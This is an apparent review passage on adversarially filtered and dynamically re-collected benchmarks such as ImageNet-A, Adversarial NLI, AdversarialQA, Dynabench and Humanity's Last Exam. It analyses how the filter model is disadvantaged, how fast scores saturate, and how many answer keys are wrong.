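In the language studies that allow an estimate, a model loses about 2 to 9 points from being the filter model. The lowest estimates come from SNLI, which tested separately trained copies of the filter model. The highest comes from TruthfulQA, which tested GPT-3 itself with the same prompt. On CounterAnimal, the CLIP model used to select the backgrounds lost 6 to 7 extra points, which is within this range.

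ResNet-50, the filter model, scores zero on ImageNet-A, so its penalty relative to another network of equal ImageNet accuracy is that network's ImageNet-A score. DenseNet-121 scores 2.2% and DeiT-tiny 7.25%, which suggests that ResNet-50's penalty relative to other networks trained only on ImageNet was a few percentage points.

A retrained ResNet-50 did no worse on ImageNet-A than DenseNet-121, but Phang and colleagues' retrained language models did fall behind their peers. One likely reason is that the retrained language models shared a base model with the originals, while the retrained ResNet-50 shared only its architecture and training images with the original. Scores of about 2% on ImageNet-A also leave little room for one model to do worse than another.

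The language figures are a weaker guide to CLIP and its successors. Phang and colleagues compared models of broadly similar design, all trained on ordinary text, so these models probably resembled one another more than CLIP resembles a ResNet-50. GPT-5.6 on the Ukrainian exam is a closer parallel because it was much stronger than the filter model and its answers differed. The filter added about 10 points to GPT-5.6's lead of 21. ImageNet-A's stricter filter may well have added more to CLIP's lead over ResNet-50.

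## Does collecting new examples against each new model solve the problem?

A fixed test set like ImageNet-A remains filtered against the same old model. Dynamic re-collection instead gathers new test sets in rounds, each against the best model of the time. This keeps the test hard for new models, and at least one such test has stayed difficult for years. But the target model is still at a disadvantage, and it is now the newest model instead of an old one. Scores from different years also become harder to compare.

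### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI in three rounds. In each round, paid workers wrote hypotheses to fool the current model, and other people checked the successful ones before they went into the test set. The team then trained a stronger model on the examples collected so far, including those the old model had got right, and made it the target of the next round.

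| Round | Filter model | Added training data | Passages | Confirmed error rate | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa-Large | A fact-checking set and round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa-Large | Round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

Rounds 2 and 3 used several copies of RoBERTa, trained from different random seeds, and each attempt by the workers went to a copy picked at random. This made it harder for them to exploit the quirks of a single copy.

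The confirmed error rate is the share of all written examples that the model got wrong and the checkers approved. It has an advantage over accuracy on the finished test because it also counts the examples that the model got right. Selection pushes a filter model's accuracy on its own round to zero or well below chance, however good the model is, but its confirmed error rate can be high or low. The fall from 18.3% to 8.1% suggests that RoBERTa was harder to fool than BERT. However, the limit on tries also rose from five to ten after round 1, which lowers the rate because workers could make more attempts on the passages where the model was hardest to fool.

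The next table gives accuracy at release; guessing would score 33.3%. The last three models were trained on the same data, which included all three rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, filter model of round 1 | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, filter model of round 2 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, filter model of round 3 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| BERT, trained on all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
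| RoBERTa, trained on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet, trained on all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

No round targeted XLNet, another language model from 2019. RoBERTa beats XLNet by 6 points on round 1, which targeted BERT, but trails it by 2 and 4 points on rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa. On ordinary MNLI questions, RoBERTa leads XLNet by about 1 point. RoBERTa's lead over BERT also shrinks, from 16 points on round 1 to less than 1 point on rounds 2 and 3. Training on thousands of examples that RoBERTa had gotten wrong did not remove its disadvantage on those later rounds. The passages also changed between rounds, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of selection, but the rankings shift in the direction we would expect from it.

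Models can score above chance without reading the passages. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa on the same data but showed it only the hypotheses, and it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. Those scores are within 3 points of the RoBERTa that also saw the passages, so in 2019 the writers' choice of words could account for most of the models' accuracy above chance on these rounds.

### Seven years of scores

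Most later researchers tested models only on round 3, the hardest, so progress on the other rounds is hard to trace. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on round 3, but the full model, given a few worked examples, closed almost half of the gap between guessing and the best score.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. None scored above 70% on round 3, while the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the other inference tests. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six small and mid-size open models, using macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. With examples in the prompt, the highest scores were 66.8 for Gemma 3 27B, 64.1 for Qwen 3 30B and 63.9 for Phi-4.

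Over five years, the best score on round 3 in these comparisons rose by about 20 points, from 48.3% to just under 70%. RoBERTa gained 38 points on HellaSwag within months of that benchmark's release. Collecting new examples may explain some of the difference, since round 3 targeted a model that had already learned from the first two rounds. Developers also had little reason to work on the test. According to Madaan and colleagues, GPT-3 was the only major language model released with a reported score on natural language inference.

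The 70% isn't a ceiling for current models. Madaan and colleagues tested base models, which haven't been further trained to follow instructions, and took the most probable answer letter without letting the models reason in writing. Perez and colleagues' models are also much smaller than the strongest models of 2026. Bad labels probably explain only a little of the remaining gap, because an expert who reviewed 500 examples from each round called only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

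### AdversarialQA: three targets of rising strength

Adversarial NLI changed its passages, training data and filter model together. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) kept the procedure fixed and changed only the model. Workers read a passage, wrote a question and marked the answer in the text, then saw the model's answer. They beat the model if its answer shared too few words with theirs.

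The targets were BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and an older reading model called BiDAF, all trained on SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions. Workers beat BiDAF in 59.4% of attempts, BERT in 47.1% and RoBERTa in 44.0%. The team collected 12,000 questions against each model and released them together as AdversarialQA.

Each target model scores zero on its own set under exact-match scoring. Copies retrained on the same data from a new random start scored between 12% and 19%. A retrained ResNet-50 scored only about 2% on ImageNet-A, where two networks had to get a picture wrong on ten crops each. For these sets, one wrong answer from one model was enough to include an example, so chance played a larger part in the selection.

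The following scores come from a separate comparison of newly trained models that learned only from SQuAD.

| Tested on the questions written against | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 11.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| BERT | 46.4% | 24.4% | 17.3% |
| RoBERTa | 48.9% | 31.3% | 16.1% |
| People | 62.6% | 63.9% | 58.7% |

Most of the added difficulty affects other models as well as the target. BiDAF does worse on the questions written against the stronger models than on those written against itself, and RoBERTa scores 18 points lower on the questions written against BERT than on those written against BiDAF. But the target is also at a disadvantage relative to other models. RoBERTa leads BERT by 2.5 points on the BiDAF questions, where neither was the target. It leads by 6.9 points when BERT is the target and trails by 1.2 when RoBERTa is. Both results differ from the 2.5-point lead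 by about 4 points, within the range of 2 to 9 points from the filtering studies.

The questions written against BiDAF, the weakest target model, lost their difficulty fastest. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 59.8% on the BiDAF questions, close to the human score of 62.6%, but only 41.6% on the questions written against RoBERTa itself. BERT, with the same training, scored 43.0% on the RoBERTa questions. Bartolo and colleagues concluded that sets written against weak models risk going out of date, but found that stronger models could still learn from them.

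The questions as a whole have become easier for later models only slowly. Perez and colleagues measured how much the words in a model's answer overlapped with those in the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemma 3 27B scored 55.6 without examples and 68.5 with 48. On the same measure, the 2020 RoBERTa averaged 64 over the three sets after training on 30,000 questions of this kind, and people scored between 74 and 79.

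### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), at Facebook and several universities, tried to turn these one-off projects into a permanent system. Their paper, *Dynabench*, describes a website where anyone could try to fool current models, other people would check the examples, and the results would feed into the next round. They wanted to measure how often a model fails when people are looking for its weaknesses, which they considered more informative than its average accuracy on another fixed test.

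The site began with four tasks: natural language inference, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis (whether a text is positive, negative or neutral) and hate speech detection. Its main measure was the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that human checkers confirm, divided by the number of examples.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
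| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Reading questions | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues warn that these rates aren't necessarily comparable between tasks, because the tasks used different models and their websites gave writers different instructions. Even within one task, the rate depends on how researchers count. Nearly all the inference examples came from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues had reported a confirmed error rate of 9.5%, not 33%. The two teams probably counted attempts differently. Researchers would have to agree on a counting rule before they could use the rate to track progress over several years.

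The hate-speech task provides better evidence of progress because the team also tested the final model on examples that weren't written against it. Trained analysts wrote the task's examples over four rounds, and the target model's error rate fell. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

Three of Dynabench's creators and another researcher later used its software for a 20-round study of inference. But developers of large language models by then rarely reported inference results, so the platform's largest task did not become a standard way to compare new models.

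### Fixed and re-collected tests compared

| | Fixed filtered set | Re-collected sets |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing scores across years | Direct, because the examples stay the same | Only if researchers rerun old and new models on the same rounds |
| Model at a disadvantage | The original filter model | The latest target |
| Cost | Paid once | Paid every round, and usually rising |
| Drift from the ordinary task | Happens once, when the set is made | Can continue from round to round |

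Kiela and colleagues consider comparability the main obstacle to adoption, but not a new one. Machine-translation researchers have long used a new test set each year, and they do not compare a score from 2014 with one from 2016. Kiela and colleagues proposed testing models on every round and on good fixed sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They also planned to have developers submit working models, so that the platform could rerun old models whenever it added a round. If each model were scored only on the round collected against it, scores would stay near the bottom however much the models improved.

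The penalty on the newest model matters most when researchers want to know which of two current models is better. If the best model is always the target, a slightly weaker rival can score higher, as XLNet did on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI. ImageNet-A distorts comparisons between modern models less, because none of them was used to filter it, but comparisons with ResNet-50, the filter model, are unfair. Comparing a model released after the latest round with that round's target is unfair for the same reason.

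Kiela and colleagues put the cost of Adversarial NLI at about $1.00 per example, including checking, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each. The cost per example tends to rise as models improve, because more attempts fail to fool them. Kiela and colleagues argue that these datasets may stay useful longer and prove good value.

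The drift is easiest to see in AdversarialQA. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on four sets of 10,000 questions and tested it each time on ordinary SQuAD questions. Its word-overlap score was 82.8 after training on ordinary questions, 80.0 after training on questions written to fool BiDAF, 75.1 on those written to fool BERT and 72.1 on those written to fool RoBERTa. The stronger the target model, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary questions. Adding the full SQuAD training set to the new questions removed the loss, so a model can learn both kinds together.

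A later round can also test different skills. More than 30% of the examples in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI involved numbers, often dates and ages, but far fewer did in round 3. A lower score on round 3 therefore doesn't mean a model is worse at the same skills. To limit such drift, the sentiment team on Dynabench had workers edit sentences from real reviews instead of inventing their own, which also produced more varied language.

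### Automating the writers

*VAULT* (2025) describes a cheaper approach in which language models both write and check the examples. Llama 4 Scout writes hypotheses to fool a small RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, and three language models, including Gemma 3 27B, check the labels. The filtered version keeps only the examples on which all three agree.

This would make frequent rounds affordable, but it works best when the target model is weaker than the checkers. A hard but valid example is discarded if any checker gets it wrong. Language models also tend to make similar mistakes, so all three checkers can agree on a wrong label and let it through. Collecting against the strongest current model would require checkers that are more reliable than that model on the examples it gets wrong.

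### Rewarding models for being different

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object both to filtering examples against a model and to writing new ones to fool it. They argue that selecting examples a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Another model can lead the ranking by making fewer errors than the target model, or just different ones, because the test contains no examples chosen for that other model's errors. The same selection effect lets a model as accurate as ResNet-50 score well above zero on the images that ResNet-50 misclassifies.

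Bowman and Dahl worry that this effect will shape research. A developer could deliberately avoid the target's training data so that the new model shares fewer of the target's mistakes. The new model would rank higher without understanding language any better, and researchers might mistake its difference from the target for a discovery.

Their other concern is that the new test will leave out skills the target model already has. For example, if the target handles negation perfectly, the test will contain few or no examples where negation matters, and a later model could lose that skill without anyone noticing. ImageNet-A misses a later classifier's new failures in the same way.

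Kiela and colleagues acknowledge several of these risks. They recommend keeping the old rounds, to detect when a newer model has lost a skill, and adding ordinary examples to the adversarial ones. If a test depends too heavily on one target, they suggest using many architectures with several random starts each. Their fourth round of inference questions used two architectures. The earlier rounds used several RoBERTa models in turn as the target, and RoBERTa models still scored below chance, so new random starts alone are not enough.

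Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet when collecting examples. They assume that a varied group of good models makes mistakes similar enough to those of future models for the examples to remain useful. This assumption becomes more plausible as models improve, but they acknowledge that there is no guarantee.

Bowman and Dahl would rather fix ordinary tests, with better-designed questions, more reliable labels and many more examples. Getting enough examples is a serious obstacle. A few thousand can usually distinguish a model with 80% accuracy from one with 81%, but distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Selecting hard examples avoids much of that increase, which helps explain its appeal.

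They do see a use for adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool each of several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures. Because people target every system, none gains an advantage from examples being selected against a different one. Dynabench's error rate approximates this comparison when the same writers test all the models with the same instructions and number of tries.

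### Twenty rounds

Three rounds are too few to show whether writers keep finding new weaknesses or just chase one model's quirks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on a small version of the inference task. They used only ten passages and asked whether each hypothesis definitely followed from its passage. Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round:

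- One group wrote without a model.
- One group tried to fool the same RoBERTa throughout.
- One group tried to fool a RoBERTa that the team retrained after every round.

The team then trained new models on each collection and compared them on about 1,000 questions. Experts wrote these questions without using any model, so the test avoided the main difficulty with ImageNet-A.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary examples did best. By round 20, the model trained on examples from the changing target did best, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies that model was about 79% accurate. The model trained on examples from the fixed target scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

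The changing target also led to more varied examples. They used more distinct words and resembled one another less than those from the other two groups. Their sentences also became more complex over the rounds, while the other groups' sentences stayed about the same. This is evidence that repeated rounds don't inevitably narrow a data set to a few odd weaknesses.

The examples also helped another language model, ALBERT. When Wallace and colleagues trained it on each of the three collections, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary examples, 84.6% with those from the fixed target and 85.8% with those from the changing one. ALBERT had never been the target, so the examples did more than correct RoBERTa's particular mistakes.

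The advantage did not extend to other inference tests, including part of MNLI, where all three collections gave similar results. The examples written against the changing target also cost about twice as much each, although in the later rounds a smaller number of them could match many ordinary ones. The experiment measured the collections' value as training data, and examples that are good for training can still make an unfair test if they are mostly ones that a single model got wrong.

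### Why repeated rounds can stall

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether collecting new examples against each new model must keep producing better models, even under generous assumptions. They assumed that people can find all the errors of the current classifier. The next training set combines, in equal shares, the original data and the errors of each classifier so far. Developers can always train a classifier whose error rate on that mixture is at most $\varepsilon$, and the final prediction is a majority vote of all the classifiers.

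Three rounds help a great deal. The second classifier trains on a mixture that is half original data and half the first one's errors. Since its total error is at most $\varepsilon$, it can fail on at most $2\varepsilon$ of those earlier errors. The first classifier fails on at most $\varepsilon$ of the original data, so both fail on at most $2\varepsilon^2$ of it. The third classifier trains on equal thirds and can fail on at most $3\varepsilon$ of each earlier classifier's errors. A vote of three is wrong only where at least two are wrong, so adding up the pairs gives

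$$2\varepsilon^2+3\varepsilon^2+6\varepsilon^2=11\varepsilon^2.$$

If each classifier can reach an error rate of 1%, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time.

More rounds of collection may add nothing, because every classifier can fail on the same few examples while they remain a small share of the training data. Suppose the pool has 10,000 examples, the allowed error rate is 4%, and each classifier fails on 100 examples, of which two are always the same and 98 are new. People report all 100. The next classifier learns the 98 but fails again on the two, an error rate of 2% on the reported examples. It also fails on 100 examples from the original pool, or 1%. Both rates are within the allowed 4%, so the developers don't have to correct the two errors.

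The majority vote corrects the changing failures, because only one classifier gets each one wrong, but the two permanent failures remain because all the classifiers share them. Shirali and colleagues extend this construction to any number of rounds and show that the error can stay at or above $\varepsilon^2/8$, which is 0.02% in this example.

The proof shows only that such a stall is possible. To see how common it is, Shirali and colleagues simulated re-collection with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and with SNLI. They kept only examples that a base classifier had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and gave the misclassified ones more weight in each new round. Over 20 or more rounds, the vote's error rate levelled off above zero on both data sets. Runs in which the classifiers' shared errors resembled those in the proof tended to end worse.

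A more complex design groups nine classifiers into three blocks of three and treats each block's vote as a single model. People look for the combined model's errors, which go into the training data for the next block. The guaranteed error is then proportional to $\varepsilon^3$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, but the constant in the proof is 543. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the guarantee improves from 0.11% to 0.054%. Above about 2%, it is weaker than the guarantee for three simple rounds. Organising nine rounds of human writing would also be difficult.

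These limits don't contradict Wallace and colleagues' gains after the fourth round. They retrained one model on all the accumulated examples instead of taking a vote, and the theory describes what can happen in a bad case. Their best model still had an error rate of 15.6%, far above the rates at which the guarantees become useful.

Wrong labels make the theoretical results worse. Suppose that 5% of the original examples have random labels and a classifier's error rate is at most one percentage point above the minimum those labels allow. It will fail on about half of the randomly labelled examples, and these failures will make up at least 71% of its errors. If its errors form half of the next training set, the share of random labels rises from 5% to at least 38%. Human checkers are meant to catch wrong labels, but checking gets harder as the questions get harder. In AdversarialQA, at least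 one of three checkers could match the writer's answer for 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa.

### Re-collection for images

People can write a new sentence in seconds, but they have to find or take a new photograph. One way to avoid this is to keep the photographs and collect new questions about them. In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, such as how many people are in it. By 2021, the best models were approaching human accuracy on VQA v2, the most commonly used set.

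Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, had people try questions on one of the best models, looking for one about each picture that it would answer wrongly. A wide range of other leading models also did poorly on the resulting questions, just as most of the failures in the language experiments carried over to other models.

ImageNet-A leaves out every picture that ResNet-50 could classify, whereas Sheng and colleagues asked people to find a hard question for each picture in the data set. Ordinary questions about the same kind of picture also exist, so researchers can measure how much harder the new ones are for a model that the questions weren't written to fool. In a classifier test, the question is always which object the picture shows, so to re-collect ImageNet-A against a modern classifier, researchers would have to search for new photographs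 and check them by hand again. The better the classifier, the more photographs they would need to search.

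## Does filtering against several models at once help?

Filtering against several models should remove most of the failures specific to one of them. Other models from the same period then have less of an advantage from not being used in the filtering. But using several models also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, and the filter can't include future models.

### What a panel keeps

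Suppose seven models each fail on 200 questions in a pool of 1,000. All seven fail on the same 100, and the answer key is wrong for ten of those. Each model also fails on 100 questions that the other six get right. The test-maker filters the pool with either one of the first six models or all six, then tests the seventh.

| A question stays if | Questions kept | Seventh model's score | Questions with a wrong key | Best possible score |
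|---|---|---|---|---|
| one chosen model fails | 200 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| all six models fail | 100 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Filtering against the panel removes the 50 points that the seventh model had earned without being better than the filter model. Real failures overlap less neatly, so each extra model removes only some of the model-specific failures, and fewer still if it resembles a model already in the panel. Adding a weaker model changes little if a stronger one in the panel already gets right nearly everything the weaker one does.

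Filtering against a panel doesn't slow later models' progress on the test. If a next-generation model solves 60 of the 90 sound questions that every older model failed, it scores 60% on the panel's set, where the older models scored zero, even though those 60 questions are only 6% of the pool. A panel therefore ties the test's difficulty to its own generation of models, much as ImageNet-A's difficulty is tied to ResNet-50's accuracy.

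### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to Biblical Hebrew. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on ImageNet-A, was a senior author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees, and the best questions won prizes from a $500,000 pool.

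Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on the panel of models. Questions with a picture went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model answered it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Four of the six models came from OpenAI, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests.

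The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 defeated the models and went to human reviewers. Two rounds of review reduced these to 6,000 candidates and then to the public set and a private one. Contributors could also revise a question after seeing the models' answers, so the process, like that of Adversarial NLI, combined filtering with writing questions to make the models fail.

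ImageNet-A was meant to contain examples that people find easy and models get wrong, but the HLE team didn't want questions like that. Second-round reviewers had a separate grade for them, below the one needed for inclusion. This should have removed some of the odd, model-specific failures that got past the panel.

### Panel models and outsiders at release

The table gives scores on the text-only questions, because two of the models can't read images.

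| Model | In the panel | All text-only questions | Mathematics | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
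| o3-mini, high effort | No | 13.4% | 18.6% | 5.2% |

Most models outside the panel had no visible advantage. Grok 2, which answers without long reasoning, scores within the range of the three panel models that work the same way. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model roughly as capable as o1, scores 0.7 points higher than o1, but each score has a margin of error of about one point.

The exception is o3-mini, which scored almost 6 points higher than o1. Its lead comes mostly from mathematics and physics, and it trails o1 in the humanities and chemistry. If being outside the panel had raised its score, the gain should have appeared in every subject. More likely, o3-mini was better at mathematics, although its weaker general knowledge could have offset a small advantage from being outside the panel in other subjects.

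Unlike ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, the panel models score above zero because their answers vary between runs, so a model that failed a question when the contributor tried it may later get it right. This probably helped o1 most, since the team ran the other panel models with the randomness turned off, which wasn't possible with o1. The multiple-choice rule also let in some questions that one panel model had already answered correctly.

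The team could have deleted every question that a panel model got right on the second run, but chose not to be that strict. They warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". By that standard, the difference between GPT-4o's 2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 5% means little.

### Later scores

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, adds three models released after HLE. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper about a different reasoning test, reports the top score on HLE's public leaderboard in early 2026.

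| Model | When | HLE score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (best panel model) | January 2025 | 8.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% |
| Leader of the public leaderboard | February 2026 | about 38% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's score is the most useful one for judging the filter. The model came out after the test and was not used in the filtering, yet it scores no higher than o1. Being new and outside the panel therefore added very little to its score, and most of GPT-5's 25% must come from something else. Developers could access the public questions by then, so later models may have learned from some of them.

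In early 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on HLE by the end of that year. A year later, the top score on the leaderboard was still well below that.

*Benchmark Health Index* ranks HLE first among 158 benchmarks for remaining usefulness. It covers models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, and its figures imply an average HLE score of about 38% for the 56 models that reported one. This average isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard scores, because it gives stronger models more weight and includes results with tools such as web search. The best of the 56 models must have scored well above this average.

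In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original under legacy evaluations. The newest models' scores on HLE-Diamond can't simply be added to the table, because removing or correcting bad questions raises scores even if the models stay the same.

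### Errors in the answer key

Like mislabelled pictures, questions with a wrong answer key pass the filter easily, because a correct answer counts as a failure. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 survivors, or 16%. Reviewers then had to catch them, but the team didn't expect reviewers to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

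Before release, the team had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and the original writers could reply to objections. The team removed or revised the kinds of question that caused problems in the first sample. The second sample then gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The HLE team's own review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the disagreement rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The team objects that a single reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These points explain part of the gap between 30% and 18%, but 18% is still high.

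*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, is the most thorough audit. Outside experts checked every question and answer, and strong models made repeated attempts at the questions to provide a second source of evidence. Where a question could be repaired without changing what it tested, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a third group chose the final version.

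| Result of the audit | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then confirmed | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The share of wrong answers could be lower than 73%, because the audit also covered the written solutions, where an error needn't affect the final answer, and questions could be marked uncertain if no suitable expert was available. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about a quarter of the set.

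A disagreement rate of 15% suggests that a model with perfect knowledge would score about 85% on the original HLE, and an error rate of 25% would lower this to 75%. Both limits are rough, because some disputed answers are right and a model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the question's writer. If they are roughly right, a score of 38% is closer to half of what is attainable than to a third.

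Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer key. Phan and colleagues had reported that models often gave wrong answers to HLE with high confidence, but some of those answers may have been right.

### Three other filters

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions and a much weaker filter. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question if at least one answer was wrong. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 38.2%, o1-preview 42.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't used in the filter, 28.9%. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Of the questions they answered, Claude got about 44% right and GPT-4o about 39%. Claude may have skipped the questions it found hardest, so its higher accuracy doesn't prove that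 the filter put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, but the overall scores don't rule it out. OpenAI reported 62.5% for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The figures in *Benchmark Health Index* imply an average of about 50% for 27 models up to April 2026. This average again gives extra weight to strong models and includes some results that used tools.

MMLU-Pro (2024) started from MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice exam questions that leading models had nearly mastered. Its makers ran eight small open models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Yi families and removed each question that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added questions from other sources and raised the number of options from four to ten. Gemma 7B, one of the filter models, scored 33.7%, and Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size that was not used in the filtering, scored 35.4%. Llama 3 8B also leads by about 2 points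 on the original MMLU, so these scores show no extra advantage from being outside the filter. Filtering with weak models still left many questions that a much stronger model from the same year could answer, and GPT-4o scored 72.6% at release. *Benchmark Health Index* reports an average of about 83% across 47 models, and Artificial Analysis also lists MMLU-Pro as a legacy evaluation.

ZeroBench (2025) has 100 difficult questions about images, and its makers kept a question only if the leading models failed on it. All 20 models in their main test scored 0%, so those scores can't show whether models not used in the filtering did better than those that were. With only 100 questions, a model with a 3% chance of answering each one correctly would still score zero about one time in twenty. Later models have made some progress. The figures in *Benchmark Health Index* imply an average score of about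 14%, though scores had been reported for only six models. The paper ranks ZeroBench 7th for remaining usefulness, behind HLE (1st) and SimpleQA (3rd) and ahead of MMLU-Pro (57th).

The order of these averages follows how hard the questions were for the best models of the time, not how many models filtered them. MMLU-Pro used eight filter models and has the highest average by far.

### What predicts saturation?

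A comparison of many benchmarks might show whether filtering against several models makes tests last longer. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only language benchmarks that were between one month and nine and a half years old. They took most of these from 61 reports by major developers and from widely cited papers, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages.

They call a benchmark saturated when the best models are too close together to tell apart and near the highest level yet observed. Their index compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap, which measures how much it could vary by chance:

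$$S=\exp\left(-R^2\right),\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88% on a test with 2,500 questions, the index is 0.90.

Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, and the team tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster:

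| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Public test questions | No clear difference from private ones |
| English only | More saturated, but these benchmarks are also older |
| Written by people or generated | Expert-made tests less saturated at similar ages |
| Fixed answer options | No clear difference from open answers |
| Age and popularity | Age matters somewhat, popularity doesn't once age is included |
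| Questions built from templates | No clear difference |

Age and test size were the study's two main predictors, but the effect of age was modest. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. By itself, that trend was not statistically significant.

Part of the effect of test size comes from how the index is defined. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises $R$ and lowers $S$ even if the scores are the same. With 250,000 questions instead of 2,500, the index in the example above would fall from 0.90 to 0.36. The finding about private tests is also weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

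The study by Akhtar and colleagues offers no evidence for or against filtering with a panel of models, because it didn't compare panels with single filter models, or filtered benchmarks with unfiltered ones. Adversarial selection wasn't one of its six hypotheses, and its sample leaves out tests with images. Akhtar and colleagues do suggest that expert-made and adversarial tests may resist saturation better, and they mention Dynabench as an example of a test that keeps changing.

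### Outsiders of the same period and later models

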